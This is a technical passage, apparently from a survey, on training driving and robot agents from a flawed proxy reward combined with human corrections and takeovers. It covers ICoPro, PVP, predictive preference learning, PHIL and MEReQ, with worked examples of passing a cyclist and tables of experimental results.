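Setting the derivatives to zero gives Q_close = 10.0 − m/2 and Q_wide = 9.6 + m/2. Q_close exceeds Q_wide by 0.4 − m, so the agent passes widely only if m is above 0.4, the same threshold as for λ. In ICoPro, m is probably large because each corrected state is sampled far more often than an ordinary one. The program draws equally large batches from the corrections and from ordinary play, although the corrections cover at most 1 per cent of the steps.

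The correction reaches earlier states in this case too, because the best value available behind the cyclist has dropped from 10.0 to 9.825 and Q-learning passes that drop back to them. Turning onto the cyclist's road becomes slightly less attractive, which is reasonable, since a car that passes widely will earn only 9.6 points.

Jiang and colleagues also apply the margin loss in states that nobody corrected. In each of these states, the loss trains the agent to prefer a pseudo-label, which is the action valued most highly by a frozen copy of the network taken at the end of fine-tuning. Human labels and pseudo-labels each get half the weight. Suppose the corrections have taught the network to leave cyclists plenty of room, and it does so on a bend that no labeller has seen. Training on the proxy reward would gradually move the car back towards the cyclist there, and the pseudo-label counteracts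 this. Pseudo-labels work much like the anchor in the KL penalty, except that the anchor is now the agent's own recent policy, which the program updates after each pass through the stored steps. Pseudo-labels preserve mistakes in the same way, though Jiang and colleagues expect the mistakes to become rarer as training goes on.

### Simulated labellers on the highway and in Atari

Most of the experiments used programs as labellers. Each was an agent that had already learned the task with Rainbow, a Q-learning algorithm that combines several earlier improvements. For every step in a segment, the program computed

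Q_L(s, a_L) − Q_L(s, a),

the labeller's own estimate of how much better its action was than the agent's. It then corrected the one state where this difference was largest. Every experiment kept the number of corrections to at most 1 per cent of the agent's steps.

The highway simulation has five lanes, 40 other vehicles and five actions: change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. The labeller had trained on a reward that gave 1.5 for high speed and 0.2 for changing lane, and deducted 0.5 for low speed and 1.7 for a crash. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on that reward and on four cruder ones. One left out lane changes and gave speed more weight, and another kept lane changes but had no deduction for low speed. The other two counted only crashes. One was rescaled to give a point for every step without a crash, and the other deducted 1 for a crash and gave nothing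 otherwise.

With 1,500 corrections in 150,000 steps, ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving under all five rewards. Rainbow, which learned from the proxy reward alone, was unstable and often settled on poor driving. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version of HG-DAgger that learned from corrections alone, which amounts to ICoPro without its third phase. It matched the labeller's average speed and lane-changing habit about as well as ICoPro did, but it crashed more and covered less distance. It seems that corrections were enough to teach the driving style, including the lane-changing habit, which three of the five rewards left out, but that the reward was needed to avoid collisions. Results were similar with a second labeller, which drove more slowly and kept to the right.

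In the Atari games, the proxy reward was the sign of each change in the score. In Hero, for example, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature is worth 50, but the agent received a reward of 1 for either. The table gives average scores in the games' own points. The two columns for corrections alone use the larger number of labels.

| | Boxing | Seaquest | Alien | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
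| Labeller | 66.05 | 1,072 | 2,909 | 26,866 |
| Reward alone (Rainbow) | 1.99 | 707 | 1,320 | 19,414 |
| Corrections alone (HG-DAgger) | 24.95 | 790 | 2,067 | 13,259 |
| Corrections alone (behaviour cloning) | 21.39 | 758 | 2,360 | 14,289 |
| ICoPro, more labels | 61.52 | 1,275 | 2,360 | 23,344 |
| ICoPro, fewer labels | 61.40 | 1,167 | 1,737 | 17,863 |

Each game was tested with a smaller and a larger number of labels, which were 500 and 2,000 in Boxing, 2,000 and 8,000 in Seaquest and Alien, and 8,000 and 16,000 in Hero. The combination worked best in Boxing, though with 500 labels the results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 24 points, compared with 2.5 for 2,000 labels). In Alien, cloning the corrections did as well as ICoPro, so the reward added nothing. In Hero, ICoPro scored below the labeller even with 16,000 labels, and with 8,000 it scored below the agent that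 had no corrections. Hero has long episodes and all 18 joystick actions, and Jiang and colleagues consider it the hardest of the games.

Removing pseudo-labels lowered ICoPro's score in Boxing from 61.52 to 48.19, and removing fine-tuning lowered its score in Hero from 23,344 to 8,398. These parts matter less in simple environments such as the highway, where ICoPro was only slightly better than the versions with a part missing. In Battlezone with few labels, it did better without fine-tuning. Among the rival methods, a version of DQfD came closest, scoring 41.71 in Boxing, while PVP, which fixes the Q-values of the human's and the agent's actions at 1 and −1, scored 7.76 with these sparse labels. In Pong, ICoPro reached its labeller's perfect score with 375 labels, whereas an earlier method, ActionImitation, had used 10,000.

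But the Atari scores are weak evidence that corrections can repair a flawed reward, because the labellers had trained on the same signed rewards as the agents, only for longer. In Boxing, the labeller had practised for 10 million steps and ICoPro for 500,000. An agent can therefore reach a score of 66 from the signed reward alone with enough practice, and the score of 1.99 shows how little it learns in a short time. ICoPro's result in Boxing mostly shows that a trained player can pass on its skill quickly. If the signed reward had taught the labeller a bad habit, the labeller's corrections would have taught it to the agent too. Highway driving is a better test, since four of the five proxies differed from the reward behind the labeller's driving.

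The simulated labellers were also unusually good at choosing what to correct. A program that compares Q-values at all 25 steps will find the worst error by its own estimate. A person watching the same segment may react when the ball passes the paddle, although the useful correction is a second earlier.

### Fewer than 500 labels from people

Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with human labellers in Pong, Seaquest and the highway simulation, using fewer than 500 labels in each. The labellers read a page of instructions and watched an example video, and did not have to play the games. The paper does not state how many people took part.

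In Pong, the part of the paddle that hits the ball is a fine detail that doesn't affect the reward, because the score counts only points won and lost. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in the first version of their paper that the simulated labeller tended to catch the ball with the corner of its paddle, while the agent trained with human corrections used a larger part. The evidence is thin, consisting of one illustrated sequence of five moves and some videos, with no count of how often each agent hit the ball with each part of the paddle. The human-taught agent also played worse, winning by an average of 7.83 points, compared with a perfect 21 for the simulated labeller.

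In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and picks up divers. According to the labellers' instructions, the proxy reward gave 1 point for a fish and nothing for anything else. Over 50 test games, the agent with human corrections rescued 3.2 divers per game, while the simulated labeller, which had trained on the reward for 46 times as many steps, rescued 1.9. An agent cloned from the same human labels rescued 2.1, so the proxy reward helped with the divers even though it gave no points for rescuing them. Perhaps the agent stayed alive longer and had more chances to pick them up.

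On the highway, the instructions were to drive as fast as possible without crashing and to overtake where possible. The proxy reward was the crudest of the five and only deducted 1 for a crash. The agent learned to overtake at an average speed of 29.02. The simulation allows speeds from 19 to 30. Jiang and colleagues never obtained such driving from that reward alone.

| Highway, human labels | Average speed | Drives with a crash |
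|---|---|---|
| ICoPro | 29.02 | 22% |
| Behaviour cloning on the same labels | 27.90 | 41% |

Cloning had already made the car fast. Adding a reward that depends only on crashes cut them by almost half without slowing the car. This is better evidence than anything in the Atari table that the two signals compensate for each other's faults, because each supplied something the other lacked. The car still drove badly, crashing in more than a fifth of its drives, while the simulated labeller crashed in 10 per cent at an average speed of 24.

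### Random errors and consistent ones

Jiang and colleagues tested how ICoPro handles bad corrections by replacing a share of the simulated labels with random actions in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest. Performance held up well when the share was below 25 per cent. At 50 per cent, the agents still did clearly better than a player who made random moves half the time. The corrections still came in the most useful states, though, so the test simulated labellers who know where the agent went wrong but sometimes suggest the wrong action.

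A second test used weaker players as labellers, who could be wrong about both. In Pong, a labeller that lost by about 15 points on average still produced an agent that won by more than 10. Agents usually outperformed their labellers, but weaker labellers tended to produce weaker agents, and extra corrections from a bad enough labeller could lower the score. When the errors were random, extra corrections did not consistently lower it.

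The difference makes sense because random labels in similar states contradict each other, while a weak player makes the same mistake each time a situation comes up. The network finds no pattern in the random labels to extend to new states, so the reward and the pseudo-labels determine the agent's actions there. But it can learn a weak player's repeated mistake as easily as a good habit, and every further label reinforces that mistake.

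### Whether the errors cancel

Jiang and colleagues explain their results by saying that the reward and the labeller are probably wrong in different states, so each can correct the other. This is plausible for people. A driver knows to leave room for a cyclist even though the reward omits this, and the reward registers collisions that the driver fails to anticipate. A labeller can also choose to correct only the cases that seem clear, whereas someone demonstrating a whole drive has to keep steering even when they have no idea what is best.

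They say their experiments confirm this explanation, but the experiments only show that the combination usually does better than either part alone. Nobody recorded which states the reward got wrong and which the labeller got wrong. In Atari, the explanation cannot apply to errors in the reward's design, because the labeller had learned from the same reward and would share those errors. The combination must have worked there for another reason, probably that the labeller had finished learning and the agent had not.

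Even if the errors fall in different states, they may not cancel, because the agent still has to follow the right source in each state. ICoPro has no way to identify that source and adds the losses with fixed weights. In the simplified calculation above, the agent follows the correction over the reward if m exceeds the reward lost by doing so, so m is subject to the same condition as λ. If following a correct detail loses more reward than following a labeller's mistake, no weight makes the agent choose correctly in both states.

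Jiang and colleagues left a theory of when this combination works to future research, and existing results cover only parts of the problem. Kim and colleagues (2013) proved a bound on the error in the Q-values at each round of training. Their formulation allows for mistakes by the expert but assumes the reward is correct. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, study how flawed reward models can speed up learning from human comparisons. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors by whether they help or harm an agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly, but it does not cover human corrections.

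*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) comes closest to an answer. Its method keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction term to add to it. A person compares trajectories of the current agent with those of a reference policy, such as an older system. Training keeps the correction near zero where the person and the original proxy agree on which trajectory is better. Where they disagree, it favours lowering the reward of the trajectory the person judged worse over raising that of the other. In the cyclist example, this would ideally deduct points for close passes and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. Unlike ICoPro, the method therefore has a rule for where to trust the proxy.

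Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the total return that the agent loses while learning. For a variant with extra exploration, the bound matches, up to a constant factor, that of an earlier method that learns from comparisons without a proxy reward. The theorem therefore shows that starting from a flawed reward does little harm, but it does not show how much doing so helps. The evidence that it helps comes from experiments on the flawed rewards of Pan and colleagues, where the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

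The proof also requires a finite set of states and a true return that is a weighted sum of known features, so someone would have to include clearance among those features beforehand. It also assumes, generously, that people choose the worse trajectory only by chance, and seldom when the difference is large. A driver who always joins the queue behind the lorry doesn't fit this assumption, and the tests with weak labellers suggest that such consistent errors are harder to overcome than random ones.

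## Driving: rating the human's action high and the action it replaced low

An agent that learns from both a reward and a person's corrections needs a rule for which to follow when they disagree. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) removes the conflict by discarding the reward. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe the method, which they first presented at a conference in 2023. A person watches the agent drive and holds down a button to take over. During the takeover the agent keeps proposing actions, which the car ignores, so the program records the human's action a_h and the agent's action a_n for the same state. It then trains the Q-value of the human's action towards +1 and that of the agent's towards −1 by minimising

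(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)².

The rest is Q-learning with the reward left out. For every step the car took, whoever was driving, the program also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′))².

Suppose the car approaches the cyclist from behind in three steps, with γ = 0.99. The agent drives the first two steps, and the human doesn't intervene. In the third, the agent proposes to go straight on, and the human takes over, steers around the cyclist and keeps control until the car has passed.

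| Step | Action | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Steer out (human) | Label | +1 |
| 3 | Straight on (agent, rejected) | Label | −1 |
| 2 | Close up behind the cyclist (agent) | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Approach (agent) | 0.99 × 0.99 | 0.98 |

The −1 doesn't reach earlier states, because Q-learning passes back only the highest value in each state, and here that belongs to the human's action. The agent learns that its approach was fine and that it should steer out next. Steering is continuous, so in practice a second network has to find the highest-valued action, and some of the −1 can reach earlier states until that network has learned to steer out. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so discounting reduces the value to 0.37 ten seconds before the takeover.

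PVP gives the same labels to a takeover that prevents a crash and one that adds ten centimetres of clearance. This helps with fine details, which a reward tends to underweight, but it also gives harmless differences of style the same two-point gap. Long takeovers cause another problem if the agent starts proposing exactly what the human is doing, because the same action then gets both the high and the low label, which pull its value towards 0.

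PVP also takes silence as approval. Peng and colleagues prove a bound on how often the car does something the human would object to during training. The discounted number of such actions is at most

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ),

where κ is the probability that the agent does something objectionable and the human fails to step in, ε is the probability that the human's own action is objectionable, and ψ is the share of steps the human drives. With κ and ε at 1 per cent and ψ at 37 per cent, the bound is 1.37, of which missed takeovers account for 1. A steady pass at 0.9 metres that looks safe until it is over is that kind of miss.

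*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, PVP's forerunner, which also learned without a reward. HACO raised the Q-value of the human's action and lowered that of the agent's, without fixing a target for either. It also penalized the agent at the start of each takeover, and the penalty grew with the angle between the two actions (each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration). Without the penalty, the agent drove straight for the edge of the road, because a takeover raised its Q-values. With a flat penalty of 1 per takeover, it learned not to move at all. The full method reached its destination in 83 per cent of test drives after about 50 minutes of training, but it drove timidly because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and the agent learned to do the same.

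### Forty thousand steps with a person at the controls

Peng and colleagues tested PVP mainly in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and other obstacles. They trained the agent on 50 scenes and tested it on 50 others, with no human involved in the tests. The table gives the results when people used a keyboard. TD3 and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the simulator's reward, and PVP is a modified TD3.

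| | Human steps | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test drives that reached the destination | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| PVP with the reward added | 12,800 | 40,000 | 30 | 76% | 0.77 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| TD3 | none | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
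| SAC | none | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |

PVP used one twenty-fifth as many training steps as TD3 and crashed far less during training, but its finished agent crashed nearly twice as often per drive as TD3's. The human demonstrators crashed 0.39 times per drive. PVP relied heavily on its Q-learning loss to pass values backwards, and without that loss it succeeded in only 22 per cent of drives.

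In CARLA, a driving simulator in which the agent saw the road from above, PVP succeeded in 73 per cent of drives after 24,000 training steps, with a human in control for 6,600 of them. TD3 never succeeded in a million steps. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP trained for 20,000 steps in 16 minutes, with a human in control for 1,200 steps. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to perform similarly.

These figures somewhat overstate performance, because Peng and colleagues report the best version of the agent from each run. Results also vary a lot between experiments. All three developers of HACO also worked on PVP, yet in the PVP experiments HACO reached only 36 per cent with a steering wheel, down from 83 per cent earlier, despite more human driving. With a gamepad, HACO scored zero and PVP reached 92 per cent. People tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limit, and Peng and colleagues argue that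 HACO learns such extreme actions too readily because its values have no upper bound.

Five students with driving licences also rated the methods from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.8 for doing what they intended and 4.8 for performance. It scored 4.7 for "stress", where a higher number meant participants were more relaxed. HACO scored 2.3 and HG-DAgger 3.2. Another method, which imitates takeovers and gives them extra weight, scored 4.5, too close to PVP's score to tell the two apart with only five participants. PVP was comfortable partly because its agent acts without random variation. When the researchers added randomness, people complained that the car wobbled, and success in CARLA fell to 20 per cent.

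### Putting the reward back

Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered its success rate from 86 to 76 per cent in MetaDrive and from 73 to 47 per cent in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. The size of the reward is another possible cause. MetaDrive gives one point per metre of progress, plus a little for speed and 10 for arriving, so a good drive earns about 350 points. A car travelling at 10 metres per second earns roughly one point per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted return from a long drive is nearly 100.

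The labels then work badly unless the researchers rescaled the reward. Suppose the label and the reward affect the value of the human's action equally. That value settles at about 50, halfway between the label's 1 and the reward's 100. Any other action that the agent once tried in that state without a takeover keeps its value of nearly 100, so the +1 label makes the human's action look worse than that one.

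The rejected action can also cause problems. If the agent once passed closely while the supervisor was looking elsewhere, the close pass also gets a value from the reward, and its learned value settles between −1 and 100. If the wide pass earns c points less reward than the close one, its learned value is higher by 1 − c/2. The agent therefore passes widely only if c is below 2. This is the same as the condition on λ, with the penalty fixed at two points. In MetaDrive, two points are the reward for two metres of progress.

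Dividing the reward by 100 would reduce ordinary values to about 1. But the labels would then outweigh any loss of up to 200 of the original points, more than half of what a whole drive earns, and the agent would copy almost every mistake the human made. The margin loss that Jiang and colleagues use in ICoPro avoids this problem because it requires the human's action to be valued only 0.05 higher, whether the values are near 1 or near 100.

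Discarding the reward makes the most sense when no usable one is available. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way, each within 15 minutes. One task, which is hard to simulate, was to move forward and stop if a person jumped in front. Unlike PVP, their version also imitates the human's actions directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the +1 and −1 labels on a real unmanned ground vehicle, with a network that predicts a distribution of values instead of a single number.

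Discarding the reward hurts the agent when the reward contains information that the supervisor rarely demonstrates. A person who prevents crashes gives the agent few examples of what leads to one, and in MetaDrive the version with the reward crashed less, both in training and in tests (though apparently in a single run). Without the reward, nothing corrects the human's mistakes either. PVP assumes that people always demonstrate good actions, and Peng and colleagues propose penalising known bad outcomes when that assumption fails, which would bring back a small part of the reward.

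### Extending one takeover to the next few steps

With or without a reward, PVP labels only the states in which a human took over. A careful supervisor steers away early, so the agent may get no labels for the states closer to the cyclist that it would have reached on its own. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses prediction to supply labels for those states.

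Once a second, their program takes the agent's proposed action, simulates the car repeating it for ten steps, and draws the resulting path on the screen as a row of dots. The supervisor can see where the car is heading and decide whether to take over for the next second. At each step of a takeover, the program also predicts the next L states that the agent's action would have led to. It records in each of them that the human's action a_h is better than the agent's a_n. The agent has no Q-values. Its policy π trains on the loss

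−log σ(β log π(a_h | s) − β log π(a_n | s)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, plus an ordinary imitation loss in the states where the human really drove.

The method assumes that the human would do the same thing in the predicted states as in the real one. In the close pass from the first section, the human steers out by 2 degrees from 20 metres back. With L = 4 and a speed of 10 metres per second, the last predicted state is 4 metres further on, and reaching the same clearance from there takes 2.5 degrees. From 10 metres past the real state, it takes 4 degrees. So 2 degrees is increasingly too little, but it is still better than going straight on, and the loss depends only on that comparison.

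This probably explains a result from tests in which a program acted as the supervisor. An agent that simply imitated the human's action in the predicted states succeeded in 36 per cent of drives, compared with 42 per cent for an agent that ignored those states. Adding the preference loss raised success to 81 per cent, but using it without the imitation loss gave only 4 per cent.

With human supervisors in MetaDrive, the method reached a success rate of 76 per cent after 10,000 steps, compared with 46 per cent for PVP. The whole experiment took 12 minutes. In a session that Cai and colleagues filmed, the supervisor gave about 1,800 steps of demonstration, or three minutes of simulated driving. The average was 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. When a simulated robot arm had to wipe a table, the method reached 80 per cent with 200 expert steps, while PVP reached 58 per cent with 2,300.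 The advantage was smaller when the task was to fit a metal ring over a peg. There the method reached 51 per cent and PVP reached 35 per cent, with about the same amount of expert data.

Cai and colleagues also prove that the agent's shortfall in return, compared with the human, is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist.

Here ε is how much worse the agent does on the preference loss than the human's policy would, δ_pref is how wrong the labels are, and δ_dist is how much the labelled states differ from those the agent visits. Looking further ahead reduces δ_dist and increases δ_pref. In the MetaDrive tests, success rose as L increased to 4 and declined at larger values.

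The predictions can also be wrong. When Cai and colleagues added random noise to the predicted states, the method still outperformed the other methods in driving and table wiping with noise up to a quarter of the state's magnitude. For the ring, the limit was an eighth. When they replaced the full simulation with a simple formula for the car's motion that assumes everyone else on the road is standing still, success fell only from 81 to 78 per cent.

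A consistent error of that kind could matter more beside a cyclist. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second would move 5 metres by the end of the displayed path, so a supervisor could misjudge where the car will pass. The tests don't cover this, because a program stood in for the human supervisor.

### Correcting a robot's plan before it moves

Those experiments were all simulated. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, brought the approach to a real robot arm with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the room, 1.5 seconds ahead. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes control before the robot follows it.

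During a takeover, the robot in PHIL still makes a plan every half-second but doesn't carry it out. PHIL pairs each rejected plan with the movements the robot actually made over the following 1.5 seconds. Both start from the same real position, so the method doesn't rely on guessing what the human would do in a predicted state. It leaves out the last plan shown before the operator lets go, since the operator evidently found that plan acceptable. PVP has no such exception and would label it −1.

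The arm had to pick up a banana, fold a towel, put a carrot in a pot on a stove, and put a lemon in a drawer. With five episodes of correction per condition, PHIL succeeded in 70.3 per cent of trials on average, compared with 44.0 per cent for HG-DAgger without the preview. With a larger pretrained model on three of the tasks, PHIL averaged 76.9 per cent and HG-DAgger 57.8 per cent.

Those comparisons change both the preview and the training loss. Further tests separated them, using the fewest demonstrations and 25 trials per task. These are the averages over the four tasks:

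| Training method | Corrections without preview | Mixture | Corrections with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (imitates the corrections) | 37% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL (prefers each correction to the rejected plan) | 31% | 12% | 54% |

The preview alone made little difference to HG-DAgger. Without the preview, the preference loss did worse than imitation. Together they gave the best average, but HG-DAgger with two previewed episodes and three ordinary ones came within two points, a gap that chance could easily produce in 100 trials. The same mixture made PHIL perform much worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a late correction starts with the robot undoing an error, and the preference loss then teaches it to favour that movement over plans that were otherwise sound.

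The preview had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. In 120 successful runs, robots that HG-DAgger had trained on ordinary corrections made 214 recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. Training on previewed corrections reduced that to 21. A success rate doesn't reflect these movements, since every run finished the task. A car whose supervisor always takes over late could learn a similar habit of drifting towards each cyclist and then swinging away.

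## Inferring the missing part of the reward from corrections

The methods so far teach the agent which actions people prefer in which states. An agent can also infer from the corrections what the person cares about, and then work out for itself which actions achieve it. Suppose the person's reward is

r_human = r_prior + r_residual,

where r_prior is the reward that the agent's existing policy, the prior policy, already maximises. For the car, r_prior is the proxy reward for progress without collisions, and the residual reward is whatever each metre of clearance is worth to the driver. Only the residual is unknown. If it is simple, a few corrections might be enough to find it, and the agent keeps what it has already learned about driving.

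### Learning from a push

An early version of this idea comes from research on robot arms that work next to people. When someone pushes an arm off its path, a standard controller gives way and then returns to the path as soon as the person lets go. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people push for a reason, so the robot should change its objective. Their robot scores each path by a weighted sum of features, such as the height of a cup above the table. When a person pushes, the program bends the planned path in the direction of the push and takes the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates the weights:

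new weights = old weights + η · (features of the human's path − features of the robot's path),

where η (eta) sets the size of the step. The robot plans a new path with these weights and carries on with the task.

The rule follows from a simple model of the person, in which people are more likely to choose a path the higher its reward minus the effort of pushing. If the robot's initial weights are also roughly right, the rule produces approximately the most probable weights given all the pushes so far.

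Suppose a driver slows to 6 metres per second to wait for a gap and then passes the cyclist with 1.5 metres of clearance, while the agent would pass at 10 metres per second with 0.5 metres of clearance. The proxy gives 1 point for every 10 metres per second of speed and nothing for clearance, so the driver's pass again scores 0.4 less than the agent's. With η = 0.5, one correction changes the weights as follows.

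| Feature | Old weight | Human minus agent | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance, per metre | 0 | +1.0 | 0.5 |
| Speed, per 10 metres per second | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The wide pass now scores 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 more than the close one, so the agent has learned the detail from a single correction. But the correction has also lowered the value of speed on every road, which the driver never intended. The size of this side effect depends on the units. If the designer counts speed in single metres per second and sets η to 0.1, the same correction raises the clearance weight to 0.1 and lowers the speed weight from 0.1 to −0.3. This agent also passes widely, but mainly because it is now rewarded for going slowly.

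Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a robot arm carrying a cup. In each of three tasks, the arm did one thing wrong: it tilted the cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. The robot's objective had only two features, speed and the one that needed changing. Learning significantly reduced people's effort, the time they spent pushing and the robot's error compared with the standard controller. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the standard one 1.7, though they found the learning robot no easier to predict. The researchers chose the goals and showed everyone the desired path, so the study tests whether people can convey a given preference by pushing, but not how well the robot would learn their own preferences.

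### Inferring the residual from takeovers

*MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to takeovers, without requiring anyone to know the agent's original reward. The name stands for Maximum-Entropy Residual-Q Inverse Reinforcement Learning, where inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.

The method assumes that the human is noisily rational, meaning that the probability that a person drives a certain way is proportional to exp(total reward). If the wide pass earns 1 point more reward than the close one, a driver chooses it 2.7 times as often, and if it earns 3 points more, 20 times as often. People can therefore make mistakes, but they rarely make ones that lose a lot of reward.

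The residual is a weighted sum of features, and MEReQ looks for the weights that make the observed takeovers most probable. It moves the weights in the direction of

features of the human's stretches − features expected from the agent over stretches of the same length.

This rule is almost the same as the one for robot arms, except that it subtracts the agent's average behaviour instead of one planned path. The program estimates that average by running the agent's current policy in a simulator. The estimate doesn't require r_prior, because the policy's behaviour already reflects it.

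Suppose clearance is the only residual feature and the two passes are the only options. Under the model, the prior policy passes widely 40 per cent of the time, because the wide pass scores 0.4 less, and its average clearance is 0.9 metres. If the driver passes widely in nine takeovers out of ten, the human average is 1.4 metres. The clearance weight rises until the agent's average is also 1.4 metres, at 2.6 points per metre. The wide pass then scores 2.2 more than the close one, which makes it about nine times as likely, since exp(2.2) is about 9. If the driver passed widely every time, the averages would never meet and the weight would grow without limit, so the program stops once the difference between the averages is small enough.

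### Why the original reward can stay unknown

Each time the weights change, the agent has to adapt its policy to the new total reward. MEReQ does this with residual Q-learning, which Chenran Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. It assumes that the prior policy π is a maximum-entropy policy, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The temperature α sets how random the choices are. Taking logarithms gives

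α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the same for every action in the state. The policy's probabilities therefore show how much better one action is than another. If α is 1 and the car passes closely 60 per cent of the time and widely 40 per cent, log 0.6 − log 0.4 is about 0.4, which is exactly what the wide pass loses under the proxy.

Now let Q_R be the Q-value under the total reward minus the Q-value under r_prior. Both satisfy an equation that contains r_prior, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. This leaves the update

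Q_R(s, a) ← r_residual(s, a) + γ · α′ log Σ exp((Q_R(s′, a′) + α log π(a′ | s′)) / α′),

averaged over the possible next states s′. The sum runs over the next actions a′, and α′ is the temperature of the new policy. The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the maximum in ordinary Q-learning. The new policy chooses actions with probability proportional to exp((Q_R + α log π)/α′).

In the cyclist example, with both temperatures at 1, Q_R is 2.6 × 1.5 = 3.9 for the wide pass and 2.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 for the close one. Adding log 0.4 and log 0.6, respectively, gives 2.98 and 0.79. The difference is 2.2, so the agent passes widely 90 per cent of the time, as the driver does.

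When the two temperatures are equal, the new policy has the same form as the KL-penalised one, τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). In Diplomacy, the anchor was a model of people and the reward came from the game, whereas in MEReQ the anchor is the agent's old policy and the reward comes from people. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) notes that residual Q-learning also works when the old policy was learned only by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses it in RIFT, a method that learns from emergency stops.

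### Treating uninterrupted driving as approval

MEReQ also learns from the stretches when the agent drives without intervention. It drops the last part of each stretch, which may contain the mistake that led to the takeover, and treats the rest as if the human had driven it. Chen and colleagues found that this made training more stable once takeovers had become rare, because averages from only a few human samples are unreliable.

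Adding the approved stretches to the human average probably also corrects a bias. Takeovers happen mostly in difficult places, whereas the agent's average in the simulator covers whole drives. Suppose people take over only near cyclists, where everyone drives at about 8 metres per second, and the agent averages 14 over the whole route. If speed is among the residual features, the takeovers alone make it look as though people want to drive slowly everywhere. The approved stretches bring ordinary roads into the human average.

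As with PVP, a close pass that the supervisor misses counts as approved. Suppose the agent makes four wide passes and six close ones, and the supervisor takes over in only one of the six. The data then contain five wide passes and five close ones, with an average clearance of 1.0 metres, so the weight rises from 0 to only 0.4 points per metre. The agent now passes widely half the time, which is still an improvement. Every takeover replaces a close pass with a wide one, so further rounds would raise the weight again. An inattentive supervisor therefore slows the learning without reversing it, at least in this simple case.

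### Highway lanes and wine bottles

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on two tasks. On a simulated three-lane highway, the prior policy had learned from a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. The expert's reward also gave up to 0.5 points for keeping to the right-hand lane. In the second task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The prior policy pushed it at any height, while the expert wanted a push near the bottom, which is less likely to tip the bottle over.

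They ran each task with a simulated expert, which took over according to fixed rules, and again with a person. In the highway task, the person intervened in the simulation with a keyboard. The bottle task used a real robot arm. The table shows how many steps the expert had to control before the agent needed help less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Highway, simulated expert | Bottle, simulated expert | Highway, person | Bottle, person |
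|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEReQ | 2,252 | 2,342 | 654 | 423 |
| MEReQ without approved stretches | 1,990 | 3,338 | not tested | not tested |
| Inferring the whole reward, starting from the prior policy | 4,330 | 2,976 | 1,270 | 564 |
| Inferring the whole reward, starting from a random policy | 4,363 | 5,298 | 2,482 | 879 |

Learning only the residual roughly halved the human's work in the highway task. In the bottle task, the advantage over the method that also starts from the prior policy is smaller, and the margins of error overlap with the simulated expert. The results from trials with people are based on only three runs per method. With simulated experts, MEReQ also needed fewer expert steps on average than HG-DAgger and another imitation method, but the trials with people did not include either of these methods.

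Because the researchers knew the expert's reward in the simulated bottle task, they could also measure quality directly. The expert averaged −116 points per run. Among agents that needed the expert at most 10 per cent of the time, MEReQ averaged −141 and HG-DAgger −158, while the other methods scored between −185 and −231. So agents with similarly low takeover rates can differ a great deal in quality. The expert decided when to take over from the height of the push and the bottle's progress, but the reward also penalised jerky movement, so an agent could be jerky without triggering a takeover.

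### When the assumptions fail

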